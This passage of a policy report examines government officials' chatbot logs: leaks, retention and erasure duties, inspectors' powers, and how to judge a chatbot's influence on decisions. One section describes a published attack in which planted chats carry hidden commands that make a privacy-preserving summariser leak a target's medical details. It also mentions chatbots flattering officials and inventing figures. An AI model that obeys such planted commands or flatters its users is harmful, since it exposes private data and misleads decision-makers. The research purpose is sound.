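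The publishers separately demanded a sample of the chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the sample was 20 million consumer conversations, chosen at random from December 2022 to November 2024. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Stein upheld the order to produce them on 5 January 2026, and that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs. If OpenAI drew the sample from 20 billion conversations, an official who had 1,000 conversations in those two years had about a 63 percent chance that at least one was included, or about 33 percent if it drew from 50 billion.

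In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs after removing identifying details, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI copyright cases. The publishers' lawyers and consultants may see the 20 million conversations but may not publish them. The ban on publishing makes a public leak much less likely, but giving these people access adds another group whose computers a spy could target. The case was still awaiting a ruling in November 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

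Removing names from the logs does not always hide who was typing. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), which objected to handing over the 20 million chats, cited a well-known article by the law professor Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymisation. Kyle's question about podcasts would identify him even without his name, because it gave his job title and Britain has only one technology secretary at a time.

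### People named in prompts

Prompts can contain private information about members of the public. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, which the authority had not approved. The spreadsheet held data on 2,031 people involved in a programme for flood-prone homes, including their addresses, dates of birth and, for some, health information, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The authority found no evidence that anyone else had obtained the data, but the flood victims had no say in where their details went. The public learned of the breach more than six months after the upload, as iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reported.

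The Dutch city of Eindhoven also reported a data leak after employees put personal data into public AI tools. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) attributes this to ignorance and convenience rather than malice. According to Security Management's *AI waarschuwt voor datalekken bij gebruik AI chatbot*, the Dutch privacy regulator has warned that typing personal data into a chatbot can itself be a data breach, because the provider may gain access it should not have. By that standard, many breaches probably go unreported. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) reported that 55 percent of Dutch municipal employees used AI at work without formal guidelines.

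Staff can be harmed in the same way. A manager who asks a chatbot how to handle an employee's drinking creates a record that the employee doesn't know about and can't correct. Releasing the log would do more damage than the original prompt, so records officers need to remove such passages even when the manager's own conduct is of public interest. Hamish Hansford's department, for example, withheld his personal interactions with his team.

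Many officials also use the same chatbot account for work and private matters. A minister's questions about a marriage or a medical test could be more useful to a blackmailer than anything about policy. Even a search made in good faith intrudes on the official's privacy, unless the official first separates the private conversations from the work ones alone.

### Safeguards and their costs

Separate accounts avoid most of that sorting. They are cheap, but they depend on habit, and an official who has a work idea at home will use whichever app is open. Blocking the public version on work computers, as the Swedish Government Offices did, helps, but staff can still reach it from a private phone.

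If the government hosts the chatbot itself, no outside company need see the prompts, but the government has to pay for computers and security staff and may have to accept a weaker model. Government-run storage can also leak. Law360's *GSA's Google Drive Left Sensitive Files Exposed, Report Says* describes a watchdog's finding that the General Services Administration, which manages property and purchasing for the US government, had exposed sensitive files in its Google Drive to employees and contractors who should not have seen them. Under a zero-retention agreement, which is cheaper than self-hosting, the provider processes each prompt without storing it. The government then keeps the only log, so nobody can recover a conversation it fails to save.

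Encryption makes a stolen log unreadable to anyone without the key. To stop one dishonest administrator from opening it, a government can divide the key among several holders, using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The government picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives out three points on it: (1, 11) to the ministry, (2, 15) to the national archive and (3, 19) to an ombudsman. Any two holders can draw the line and find the 7, but one holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

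Divided keys slow down every legitimate search, and the log is lost for good if two of the three holders lose their parts of the key. They also protect only the stored copy, because the model normally needs readable text to answer a prompt. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it planned to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even its staff could not read them. This would also make it harder for an employer to capture the conversations unless the employer held a key.

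Logging every access to the chats deters misuse and helps investigators after an accidental exposure. When Leiden University (2026) found that 661 staff might have been able to see colleagues' personal data, its privacy office used the supplier's log files to investigate who had looked. However, an access log doesn't stop the first intruder, and somebody has to check it.

Short retention limits the damage from every kind of theft. If an official has ten exchanges each working day, a thief who breaks into a log that keeps entries for only 30 days gets about 210 exchanges, compared with about 11,000 from a log that goes back five years. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for." But short retention also makes it harder to find out later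 how the official reached a decision.

### Duties to delete and duties to keep

The law doesn't always allow logs to be deleted quickly. In autumn 2026 two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives pressed for records of President Trump's use of AI. Dille (2026), in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*, reported that the White House may have a legal duty to keep them. Those logs would interest foreign intelligence services more than almost any others.

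In Europe, data protection law can require officials to delete chat logs. Suppose a woman writes to a minister about her daughter's illness, an aide pastes the letter into a chatbot for help with a reply, and the woman later asks the ministry to erase her data. The General Data Protection Regulation gives her a right to erasure, with exceptions that include data a public body has a legal duty to keep. If the aide used the chatbot only to improve the reply's grammar, the ministry has little reason to keep the chat, since it has the letter on file. If the aide also asked whether the daughter should receive a benefit, the chat may be evidence of how the ministry decided her case, and the woman may need it for an appeal. The ministry could replace the names with a code and keep the rest, but a rare illness in a small town may still identify the family.

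After a leak, an agency can have a duty to keep a file and a duty to delete it. The New South Wales authority needed to know exactly what the worker had uploaded before it could tell people whether they were affected. Grassley asked CISA for copies of the uploaded documents, and also asked whether anyone had tried to have OpenAI remove them. An agency can meet both duties by making a secure copy before asking the provider to delete its own. An official who panics and deletes the chat may destroy the best evidence of what leaked, while the provider's copy survives for another month, or much longer if a court has ordered the company to keep it.

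## Who may inspect the logs

A department that makes a secure copy of a minister's chats after a leak must also decide who may open it. The public can usually see only what the department releases on request. Auditors, parliamentary committees and judges can often see more, but only for certain purposes, and some of them depend on the officials whose logs they would read.

### Inspectors of a British minister's log

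Britain has most of the usual kinds of inspector, but Parliament wrote none of their powers with chatbots in mind. The table shows what each could do with a minister's official chats.

| Inspector | What it may see | What starts an inspection | Whom it answers to | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister's department | Everything its own systems store | A request, a complaint or a security alert | The minister | Personal accounts, unless the minister cooperates |
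| The National Archives | Records chosen for permanent preservation | Transfer, normally within 20 years | The culture secretary | Anything the department has already destroyed |
| Information Commissioner | Information the department has withheld | Usually a requester's complaint | Parliament, and tribunals on appeal | Private and party chats |
| National Audit Office | Documents it reasonably needs for an audit | Its own decision | Parliament | The merits of a policy's aims |
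| Select committee of MPs | Usually what the department agrees to provide | The committee's own decision | The House of Commons | Papers a minister refuses to give, unless the whole House demands them |
| Public inquiry | Anything relevant, by legal order | A minister's decision to hold one | Its terms of reference, which a minister sets | Matters outside those terms |
| Court | Documents relevant to a case | A lawsuit or prosecution | Higher courts | Decisions that nobody challenges |
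| The public | Whatever no exemption covers | A freedom-of-information request | Nobody | Exempt or deleted chats |
| The AI provider | Copies on its own servers | An automatic alert, company policy or a court order | Its owners, its customers and the law | Chats with other companies' tools |

The department can normally see more of the logs than anyone else, but its staff work for the minister. JO's *Kritik mot Regeringskansliet för långsam handläggning av sju framställningar* (2025) describes how such an internal search can work. When the newspaper Dagens Nyheter asked for emails from five employees of the Swedish prime minister's office, each employee searched their own mailbox. The national security adviser searched several messaging platforms for his own direct messages. If staff are unsure whether to release a document, a minister decides. Staff also tell the political leadership before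 releasing anything that could have political consequences. Outsiders can't check a search like this, though it may well be honest.

Britain's Information Commissioner can order a department to hand over withheld chats and can read them in private. The Commissioner decides whether information law entitled the department to withhold the chats, not whether the advice in them was good. A cabinet minister can veto an order to release government information, although the Supreme Court narrowed that power in 2015.

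Part of the National Audit Office's job is to check whether the government got value for money, so it could examine a contract like Bellingham's, where an employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour one bidder. Its remit does not extend to judging policy aims, such as a health minister's aim of closing small hospitals.

A public inquiry has the strongest powers. In 2023 the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving the COVID-19 inquiry unredacted copies of Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages and notebooks, parts of which it considered irrelevant. The High Court ruled that the inquiry's chair could examine the material to decide what was relevant. An inquiry could use the same argument to see the whole of a chat in which a minister had mixed private and official questions. But ministers seldom set up an inquiry until something has gone badly wrong, and by then the log may have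 been deleted if the retention period is short.

### Presidents and prime ministers

Ordinary inspectors have less power over the most senior officials. In the United States, each federal inspector general may see all of an agency's records and look for waste or fraud without waiting for a complaint. But no inspector general covers the White House Office, where the president's closest aides work, and the federal Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the president or those aides.

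The nearest precedent for a president's complete chat log is Richard Nixon's tape recordings. After Nixon resigned in 1974, he signed an agreement with a government official that gave Nixon custody of the tapes and allowed their eventual destruction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026). Congress quickly passed a law to take possession of the tapes, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1977. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 then made the official records of later presidents public property.

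The Presidential Records Act requires a president to document official deliberations and decisions. If it applies to chatbots, as House Democrats argue, the president would have to keep a prompt about tariffs. While in office, the president alone controls the records, and the Act gives Congress no right to see them. The National Archives takes custody when the president leaves office. The public must wait five years from then to request records, and up to twelve years for some categories, such as records about appointments. Donald Trump's present term ends in January 2029, so the public could not request a prompt from 2025 before 2034. Courts and congressional committees can subpoena a former president's records earlier, but the former president or the current one can claim privilege to block access.

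Even these limited rules are disputed. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, declared the Act unconstitutional and said the president "need not further comply with its dictates". It argued that Congress has no power over presidential papers. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Supreme Court had said otherwise in Nixon's case, and that the office had ignored Congress's constitutional power to make rules for government property.

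Judge John Bates ruled on 20 May that the White House must keep following the Presidential Records Act (Bloomberg Government, *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*, 2026). The administration appealed, and in August a group of watchdogs and historians asked the appeals court to uphold the order (American Oversight, *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion*, 2026). The government argues that papers created in the White House belong to Trump (Johnson, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*, 2026). At the hearing in October, the judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his work documents ends (Law360, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). If the government wins, a president could probably delete a chatbot log without breaking any records law.

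Sweden's gap in oversight is narrower but easier to overlook. The parliamentary ombudsmen supervise public authorities, including the Government Offices, but by law they may not supervise the government or individual ministers. So when the ombudsman investigated Dagens Nyheter's complaint about slow answers, he left out the email logs of Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and his state secretary. Under the same rule, he could examine how the Government Offices handled a junior aide's chats, but not how Kristersson handled his own. A court could not easily step in either, because anyone refused a document by a Swedish minister has to appeal to the government itself.

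Sweden's parliament is responsible for supervising ministers, as Laila Naraghi, a Social Democratic member, reminded Kristersson in a formal question (Naraghi (2025), in *Regeringskansliets utlämnande av handlingar*). It does this through its Committee on the Constitution (Konstitutionsutskottet), which may demand the minutes and files of government decisions and any other government documents it considers necessary. The committee could presumably ask for a prime minister's chats on an approved workplace tool. It is unsettled whether the government holds chats on his private account.

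The committee usually starts these reviews when a member of parliament files a complaint, but it also checks a selection of government files every year without waiting for a complaint. Riksdagen's *KU:s granskning av regeringen är klar* (2026) reports 40 complaints in the review that ended in June. One review covered the document releases that the ombudsman could only partly examine. Kristersson told the committee that his office should have answered several requests faster, according to a summary by the opposition parties, *Oppositionspartiernas bedömning avseende granskningsresultat*. His office had also treated a March 2023 damage assessment as internal working material until someone requested it, then decided it was a finished official document, and staff could reclassify a chatbot conversation just as easily.

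Britain's independent adviser on ministerial conduct would need a prime minister's cooperation to see that prime minister's chatbot logs, because the adviser has no legal power to demand documents. The adviser investigates possible breaches of the Ministerial Code, the rules on ministers' conduct, and since November 2024 can do so without the prime minister's permission. The prime minister appoints the adviser and decides what happens to a minister who breaks the rules. The lack of power to demand documents mattered in 2021, when Lord Geidt, then the adviser, examined who had paid for the refurbishment of Boris Johnson's flat. Geidt did not see WhatsApp messages between Johnson and a donor until after he had published his findings. Johnson explained that he had changed his phone and no longer had access to the messages.

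### Open release and closed inspection

A government could let a reviewer with security clearance read the entire log and publish only the findings. Many governments already inspect other sensitive material this way. American judges can read disputed documents in private before deciding whether an agency must release them, and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects secret surveillance and reports on it every year.

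Closed inspection suits a log that mixes secrets with ordinary work. In the embassy evacuation example, a cleared reviewer could read all four of the minister's questions together, with their times, while the plan was still secret. The reviewer could also read the private exchanges that give the official ones context.

Publishing the logs lets more people read them, and together those readers know more than a reviewer does. A reviewer reading the logs in private would probably have missed the wrong registration fee in Kingsland's ordinance, which the city's water superintendent spotted. Publication also lets readers disagree about what a log shows, instead of having to trust a reviewer's judgement about what to include in a closed report.

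Closed inspection and public requests work well in sequence. A reviewer can read the log while the decision is still sensitive, and the public can later request the log and check the reviewer's report against it. Closed inspection alone is harder to defend for an ordinary contract or local ordinance, where there is little to protect.

One discreet reader is also probably less likely than a newspaper to make officials guard what they type.

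### Review by software

Software can summarise a very large log without showing its text to a person. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. It works in stages:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as its topic, leaving out private details.
2. A program converts each description into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar conversations into clusters.
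3. The system discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A second model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, from a sample of the descriptions.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

An analyst using Anthropic's Clio system sees conversations grouped under headings such as "debugging code", arranged from broad to narrow, with the size of each group. Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio assigned them to the right broad category 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, the final summaries revealed no private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

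At that price, sorting a minister's 2,200 exchanges a year would cost about a dollar. The same error rate would put 132 of them in the wrong category, which matters little for a general picture, but a reviewer could miss the one exchange they need. A reviewer could also miss an exchange that is labeled correctly. For example, "drafting requirements for a software contract" would accurately describe the Bellingham employee's prompts without revealing the attempt to exclude a bidder.

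Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that something is absent, reliably judge a user's intention or find rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Much official misconduct is similarly rare. Clio also discards clusters that come from only one account, so it would lose most of what was distinctive about one minister's log. When Anthropic looks for abuse of its service, it turns this filter off, and its staff can trace results to individual accounts. A government could do the same, but it would then be running a surveillance tool and would need the rules that govern one.

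The privacy protections can also fail under attack. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real conversations on other subjects. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker wrote a fake chat that resembled the target's and contained hidden commands telling the summarising model to put the target's details in the summary. The attacker then inserted one fewer copy of this chat than the minimum cluster size, so the cluster could pass the filter only if the target's chat joined it.

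The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, and was almost always right when it produced an answer. The checking model missed major leaks. The average success rate fell when the system analysed more chats. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described several defences it was exploring. In August 2026 it reported that an outside audit of the system, now called Anthropic Insights, had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover an attacker who knows the design of a study and plants chats tailored to it.

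A civil servant with an account on a department's chatbot would be well placed to try to extract other officials' chats through software-written summaries of the logs. If they knew that the minister had asked about rural hospitals in March, they could plant similar chats and wait for the summary. Software review is therefore most useful for describing how a whole department uses chatbots and for showing a human reviewer where to start. If the department publishes the summaries, a person should read them first, though that person may miss extracted material because the attack can disguise it.

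### A leader who appoints the auditor

An auditor who can be fired for an unwelcome finding may avoid making one. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors the Information Commissioner and has refused several requests for its own ministers' chatbot conversations. The Commissioner regularly rules against government departments, so this sponsorship is a smaller worry than a president's power to dismiss an inspector.

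Sweden avoids the problem of appointment by giving the review to parliament, but a prime minister normally has allies there. Naraghi (2026), in *Riksdagens kontrollmakt*, complained that in March 2026 the governing majority was blocking the committee's review of Prime Minister Kristersson's conduct in the case of his former security adviser, Henrik Landerholm. She argued that her questions about Kristersson lay outside the ongoing criminal case against Landerholm. A court later convicted Landerholm of mishandling classified information. On 1 December, a day after parliament approved Kristersson for another term, a different committee majority voted to resume the review, using legal powers the committee already had in March. *Sweden Reopens Landerholm Inquiry* (Teige, 2026) reports that the Centre Party voted with three left-leaning parties to resume it.

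Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag, the country's parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. A similar rule for chat logs would let the opposition start a review even if the government objected. The opposition could abuse the rule by demanding a review every week, so a law would need to cap the number of reviews and require each to concern a named decision.

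Closed inspection works worst when the auditor is captured, because the public cannot tell an honest report that found nothing from a dishonest one. A department can make some kinds of cheating detectable by depositing a digital fingerprint of each exchange with parliament on the same day. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a text, and changing even a comma in the text changes the string. If the program adds a long random number to each exchange before calculating the fingerprint, nobody can work out the text by testing guesses. If parliament holds 720 fingerprints and the auditor reports on 700 exchanges, 20 are missing from the report. When the government releases the log, anyone with the random numbers can check it against the fingerprints for alterations.

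Fingerprints protect only what was entered in the log. They would not show that a leader had used another phone, or that the auditor had read a damning prompt and described it as routine. The best safeguard against a misleading description by the auditor is to release the text later.

### A provider that reads the log

AI companies already inspect conversations for their own purposes. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about US politics and voting, then grouped them with its tool Clio. Its staff reviewed the clusters, read some conversations and removed accounts that had broken its rules, mostly by producing campaign material. A provider can therefore find officials' political conversations among millions of others if its contracts allow it to look.

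The provider has the data, software and staff to audit officials' chats, but it would be judging its own product. If it found that its chatbot flattered ministers or gave them false figures, it could lose the contract by publishing the result. It would also learn commercially valuable information. If a minister asked Claude how strictly to regulate AI companies, for example, Anthropic would learn about a rule before its competitors did. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used officials' chats for commercial advantage, and its published Clio results exclude business accounts.

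Only the provider can supply some information, such as the chatbot's hidden instructions and the exact version of the model. A contract can require the provider to deposit this information with an archive whenever it changes, under seal if it is a trade secret. The government can then keep the only full log under a zero-retention agreement and run its own review software. If a second company supplies that software, it may have an interest in finding fault with a competitor's chatbot, so a person should check whatever the software flags. Running the software on government computers keeps the text away from both companies.

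OpenAI discovered the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi because it could read a user's chats. A provider with zero retention, which stores no chats, may miss similar abuse of an official's account, so the government would have to watch for it instead.

### A protocol for one minister

These pieces can be combined into a protocol for the hypothetical health minister who considered closing small hospitals. No government appears to have adopted one, and most would need a new law to do so.

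The minister uses one workplace account for all official chats. The service copies every exchange into an encrypted store at the national archive, and the archive, the department and an independent reviewer each hold part of the key. Any two of them can open the log, so the department cannot block a review by withholding its part. The reviewer sees a record of each time anyone opens the log. Parliament appoints the reviewer for a single seven-year term by a two-thirds vote, so that the government normally needs some opposition support. Only the same majority can remove the reviewer.

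Four events can start a review:

- A random draw selects one in ten of the minister's major decisions.
- A quarter of the members of parliament's health committee ask for a review of a named decision.
- A security alert opens the exchange that caused it and the rest of that conversation.
- The minister asks for a review herself, as Kristersson might have done to answer his critics.

The draw alone would not be enough, because a minister who rigged ten contracts would have about a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of escaping it every time. In this example, the draw happens to select her hospital plan.

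| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The minister starts asking the chatbot about closures. Parliament receives a fingerprint of each exchange. |
| 10 June | She announces a plan to share staff between hospitals and close none. |
| 11 June | The draw selects the plan, and the reviewer publishes a notice that a review has begun. |
| 2 July | The reviewer and a cleared colleague finish reading the log for 1 March to 10 June. |
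| 5 July | They send her their draft findings, and she has 20 working days to correct errors or add context. |
| 1 September | The reviewer publishes the findings with her reply. |
| From 1 September | The department answers requests for the exchanges themselves and can no longer refuse on the ground that she is still deciding. |

At ten exchanges a working day, the reviewers would have about 700 to read. If each took three minutes, one person could finish in 35 hours, roughly a working week. Software first sorts the exchanges by subject, but it may misfile an important one, so the reviewers read every exchange except those they both agree are private.

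The published findings list the number and dates of the exchanges about hospitals, the models she used, and any chatbot text or false statement that ended up in the final plan. They quote her prompts only to support a finding of wrongdoing. In this case they include the fact that she explored and rejected other options, but not what those options were. If she had announced nothing, the deadline would be two years after her last prompt.

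The minister could avoid much of this scrutiny by asking a chatbot about closures on her own phone. The protocol therefore requires her to sign a statement every three months listing any other chatbot she has used for public business, and to hand over those chats. The reviewer can't check the statement directly, but would have reason to question her if an aide's email quoted a chatbot's answer that was missing from the store.

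## Judging whether a chatbot influenced a decision

In the hospital example, the reviewer's report lists any chatbot text that ended up in the minister's final plan. Most readers would also want to know whether she would have chosen a different plan without the chatbot. A log alone is rarely enough to answer that question, but it can help establish some simpler facts.

### Four findings

An investigator can aim for four findings, and each normally takes more evidence than the one above it in the table.

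| Finding | Meaning | Evidence from the log | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The official saw an output on the matter | The output, its time and the account | Confirmation of who was typing, or an email that passed the output on |
| Reuse of wording | Text from an output appears in the decision or a document behind it | The sentence in an output, and in no earlier prompt or upload | The final document, earlier drafts, and a search for the same sentence in other texts |
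| Reliance | The decision rests partly on a claim or option that the chatbot raised first | The first mention of it, in an output | Briefings, meeting notes and drafts from before the chat that lack it |
| Changed decision | The official would have decided differently without the chatbot | The preferences the official typed before and after the output | A dated record of what the official intended before the chat, the other advice on offer, and interviews |

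Kingsland may well have relied on ChatGPT for the $25 annual fee in its ordinance on contaminated water, since Lee Spell had accepted ChatGPT's offer to write the fee schedule. That finding would no longer hold if an older memo showed that the water department had already proposed the same fee.

A chatbot can also influence a decision without any of its words appearing in it. The hypothetical health minister dropped the idea of closing hospitals when she learned from the chatbot that ambulance journeys would be dangerously long. The plan she announced contains nothing from that conversation, so someone who only compared the plan with the conversation would conclude that the chatbot had played no part.

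It helps to specify which part of a decision the chatbot changed. In Bellingham, for example, ChatGPT changed the list of requirements for bidders, but probably not who won.

### The Pennsylvania housing plan

The one chat log that Governor Josh Shapiro's office released is a useful test of influence, because the state later published a plan on the same subject. An unnamed employee asked ChatGPT to summarise *Building Opportunity*, a report on local land-use rules by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. According to WPSU, the summary recommended more multi-family housing, lower parking requirements and permission for accessory dwelling units, which are small second homes on the same plot. It also suggested an incentive programme for local governments in "high-opportunity areas". The employee asked for more details and whether other states had succeeded with this, and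 ChatGPT praised California, Oregon and Washington.

Shapiro's Housing Action Plan, published in early 2026, attributes limited construction to "restrictive zoning, excessive parking mandates, and lengthy permit approval processes." *Governor Releases Housing Action Plan for Pennsylvania*, from the state's association of township supervisors (PSATS), lists proposals to ease parking rules, allow accessory dwellings and give preference for housing funds to municipalities that modernise their land-use rules. The plan clearly overlaps with the chat, but the administration told WPSU that the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making or determine the content" of the plan.

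The log shows that one employee was exposed to the chatbot's output. It is not publicly known whether that person worked on the plan or sent the summary to anyone who did. The passages WPSU quotes share ideas and a few common terms but no whole sentence, so they don't establish that the plan reused the chatbot's wording.

The case for reliance is even weaker because the ideas were already in circulation. In July 2025, City & State (2025) attributed the state's shortage of cheaper homes to restrictive zoning, parking minimums and lengthy permitting, nearly the same list as the plan's. Keith (2026), in *The cost of housing in Pa. is too damn high*, reviewed hundreds of pages of written recommendations to the state and found that zoning reform came up repeatedly. The state also held 18 regional roundtables and collected nearly 2,500 survey responses, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's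 *Governor Shapiro Unveils Pennsylvania’s First-Ever Housing Action Plan*.

Incentives were not new either. In October 2025 a senior member of Shapiro's staff told a group in Lancaster that the plan would rely on "incentives rather than mandates", and Keith counted at least six states that already had such programmes. The think tank's report recommends an incentive programme, along with the changes to parking and accessory dwellings. An employee who read the report without a chatbot would have found the same proposals. If the proposals did reach the plan through this chat, most of the credit or blame belongs to the report.

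The date of the chat would help a great deal, but the published details conflict. WPSU reports that the log is from the state's ChatGPT pilot, which ended in March 2025 according to Pennsylvania House Democrats. But WPSU also names the model as ChatGPT 5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025 (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025). Perhaps someone reopened an old chat and noted the model shown on the screen that day.

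The difference matters because a draft of the plan was due at the governor's office in September 2025. A chat from the pilot could have contributed to that draft, but one from mid-December came after both the deadline and the speech in Lancaster, so it could probably have affected only late revisions.

The administration also used its denial to explain why the plan carries no AI label. But Pennsylvania's policy requires a label if AI generated even a portion of the content, whether or not it influenced any decisions. A plan could include a paragraph written by ChatGPT even if officials had made every decision in it months earlier. On the public evidence, the state may well have had nothing to label, but if the plan did contain AI-generated text, the lack of "meaningful" influence on decisions would not have excused the missing label.

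### How much similar language proves

A rough calculation shows why the overlap in Pennsylvania is weak evidence. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose there are 100 housing plans, each from a state where an employee had a chat like this one, and the chat influenced the content of 20 of them. If 90 percent of the influenced plans contain language similar to the chat, that makes 18 plans. If 60 percent of the other 80 also contain it, because housing advocates everywhere use the same terms, that makes another 48. The chat therefore influenced 18 of the 66 plans with similar language, or about 27 percent.

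Finding the similar language raises the probability of influence only from 20 percent to 27 percent, because such language is just 1.5 times as likely with influence as without it (90 divided by 60). Other starting estimates would not change much either. An estimate of 5 percent would rise to about 7 percent, and an estimate of 50 percent would rise to 60 percent.

Unusual details are much better evidence. Suppose the plan had repeated an odd phrase from the chat that would appear in 30 percent of influenced plans but only 1 percent of the others. By the same arithmetic, the probability of influence would rise from 20 percent to about 88 percent. Errors are especially useful. If the passenger figures that ChatGPT made up for Bellingham's airport had appeared in a city report, it would be hard to think of another source for them.

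### When the text matches exactly

A long sentence that appears word for word in both the chatbot's reply and the official's document is close to proof that the chatbot influenced the wording, as with the mayor of Bellingham's letter for the Lummi Nation. The investigator still has to check that the official did not paste the sentence into the chat first, and that the sentence did not come from another source in both cases.

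Exact copying is much weaker evidence about the decision, because officials often ask a chatbot to write up something they have already decided. For example, when ChatGPT wrote a letter about a drone bill for Everett's mayor, her office had asked for a letter supporting the bill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investigator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the chatbot changed a decision, and that officials copy its text in 50 percent of cases where it did and 40 percent of cases where it didn't. Finding copied text then raises the probability only to about 24 percent.

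Choosing the wording is closer to making the decision when the words have legal force. If a chatbot drafts an ordinance and the council passes it unchanged, the chatbot's choice between an annual fee and a single charge determines what residents pay. An investigator should therefore treat a clause copied from a chatbot into a law or contract more seriously than a copied compliment in a letter.

People also accept text they might not have written themselves. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model turned these into paragraphs. The researchers asked them to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23 percent of the time, and most were small. Some paragraphs may have needed no editing, but a busy official has even less reason to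 look for a sentence that says slightly more than they meant. Comparing the prompt with the output can reveal such additions. If an aide decides to answer a letter about a bus route and asks a chatbot for a polite reply, a promise in the output to review the timetable is the chatbot's addition.

### What the log leaves out

A chat log may not show whether an output persuaded the official who read it, because an official who is persuaded and one who thinks the output absurd may both type nothing more. If the official asks for another answer, the log shows that the first one was unsatisfactory, but not whether the official found it too long, too cautious or unwelcome.

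The log also lacks most of what other people said. The health minister's chief of staff might have spoken to her in a corridor and warned her about ambulance journeys an hour before the chatbot did. Her civil servants might have sent a paper recommending a different plan, which she rejected because she preferred the chatbot's. Either fact would change an investigator's view of the case, but the investigator would have to find it through meeting notes, the department's files or interviews.

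A chatbot can influence a decision by leaving out an option. If a minister asks how to save money on small hospitals and the chatbot suggests only closures, mergers and shorter opening hours, she may not think of sharing staff between them. The log won't flag the omission, but an investigator can look for it by comparing the output with the options in expert reports from the same period. Running the prompt many times on the same model would show whether the model tends to omit the option, but not whether the minister would have chosen it.

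Staff briefings are probably the largest omission, because a leader who never uses a chatbot may still read its text in them every day. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025) reported that employees in the state's pilot used ChatGPT mostly for writing, research, summaries and technical help, all but the last of which usually go into a briefing. By August 2026, 721 Pennsylvania employees had access to ChatGPT Enterprise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). To find the relevant chat, an investigator would have to find out who drafted the briefing and then ask for that person's log.

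No study appears to have measured how AI-written briefings affect the leaders who read them. The nearest evidence is a shopping study, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), in which 278 Americans rated four products. They rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and a third time after seeing the other. The summaries had more influence when people saw them first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position and could displace a first impression created by a summary.

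The order may matter in a ministry too, although governing is very different from rating a dog leash for a friend. A minister usually sees the summary of a public consultation first and may never read the responses, which could correct a mistaken first impression. The Everett employee caught ChatGPT's misreading of 29 public comments only by reading them. A mayor who received just the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

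### When the official steers the answer

A chatbot's output may be slanted because the prompt was. Peter Kyle, for example, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were so slow to adopt AI, which presupposed that they were slow. An investigator could not fairly say that ChatGPT had given him that idea.

A simple check is to find where each element of the decision first appears in the log. If it first appears in a prompt or an uploaded file, the official or the file's author introduced it. The Bellingham employee named the preferred company in the prompt, so the bias in the resulting requirements came from the employee. If the element first appears in an output, the chatbot may have introduced it, although a note saved from an earlier conversation could also be the source.

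The investigator can also ask the chatbot the same question with the opposite slant. If it explains just as confidently why British small businesses have adopted AI so quickly, then the direction of the original answer came mostly from the question, and a reader should give that answer little weight as independent advice.

A chatbot can influence an official even when the official steers its answers. A minister who half favours a policy and asks for the best arguments for it may become certain of it. If the chatbot is sycophantic, the minister may also mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. The chatbot has changed the decision only if the minister would otherwise have dropped the policy, which is very difficult to prove from the log.

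### Whether people notice the influence

Officials who deny that a chatbot influenced them may be sincere. Several experiments have tested whether people can tell.

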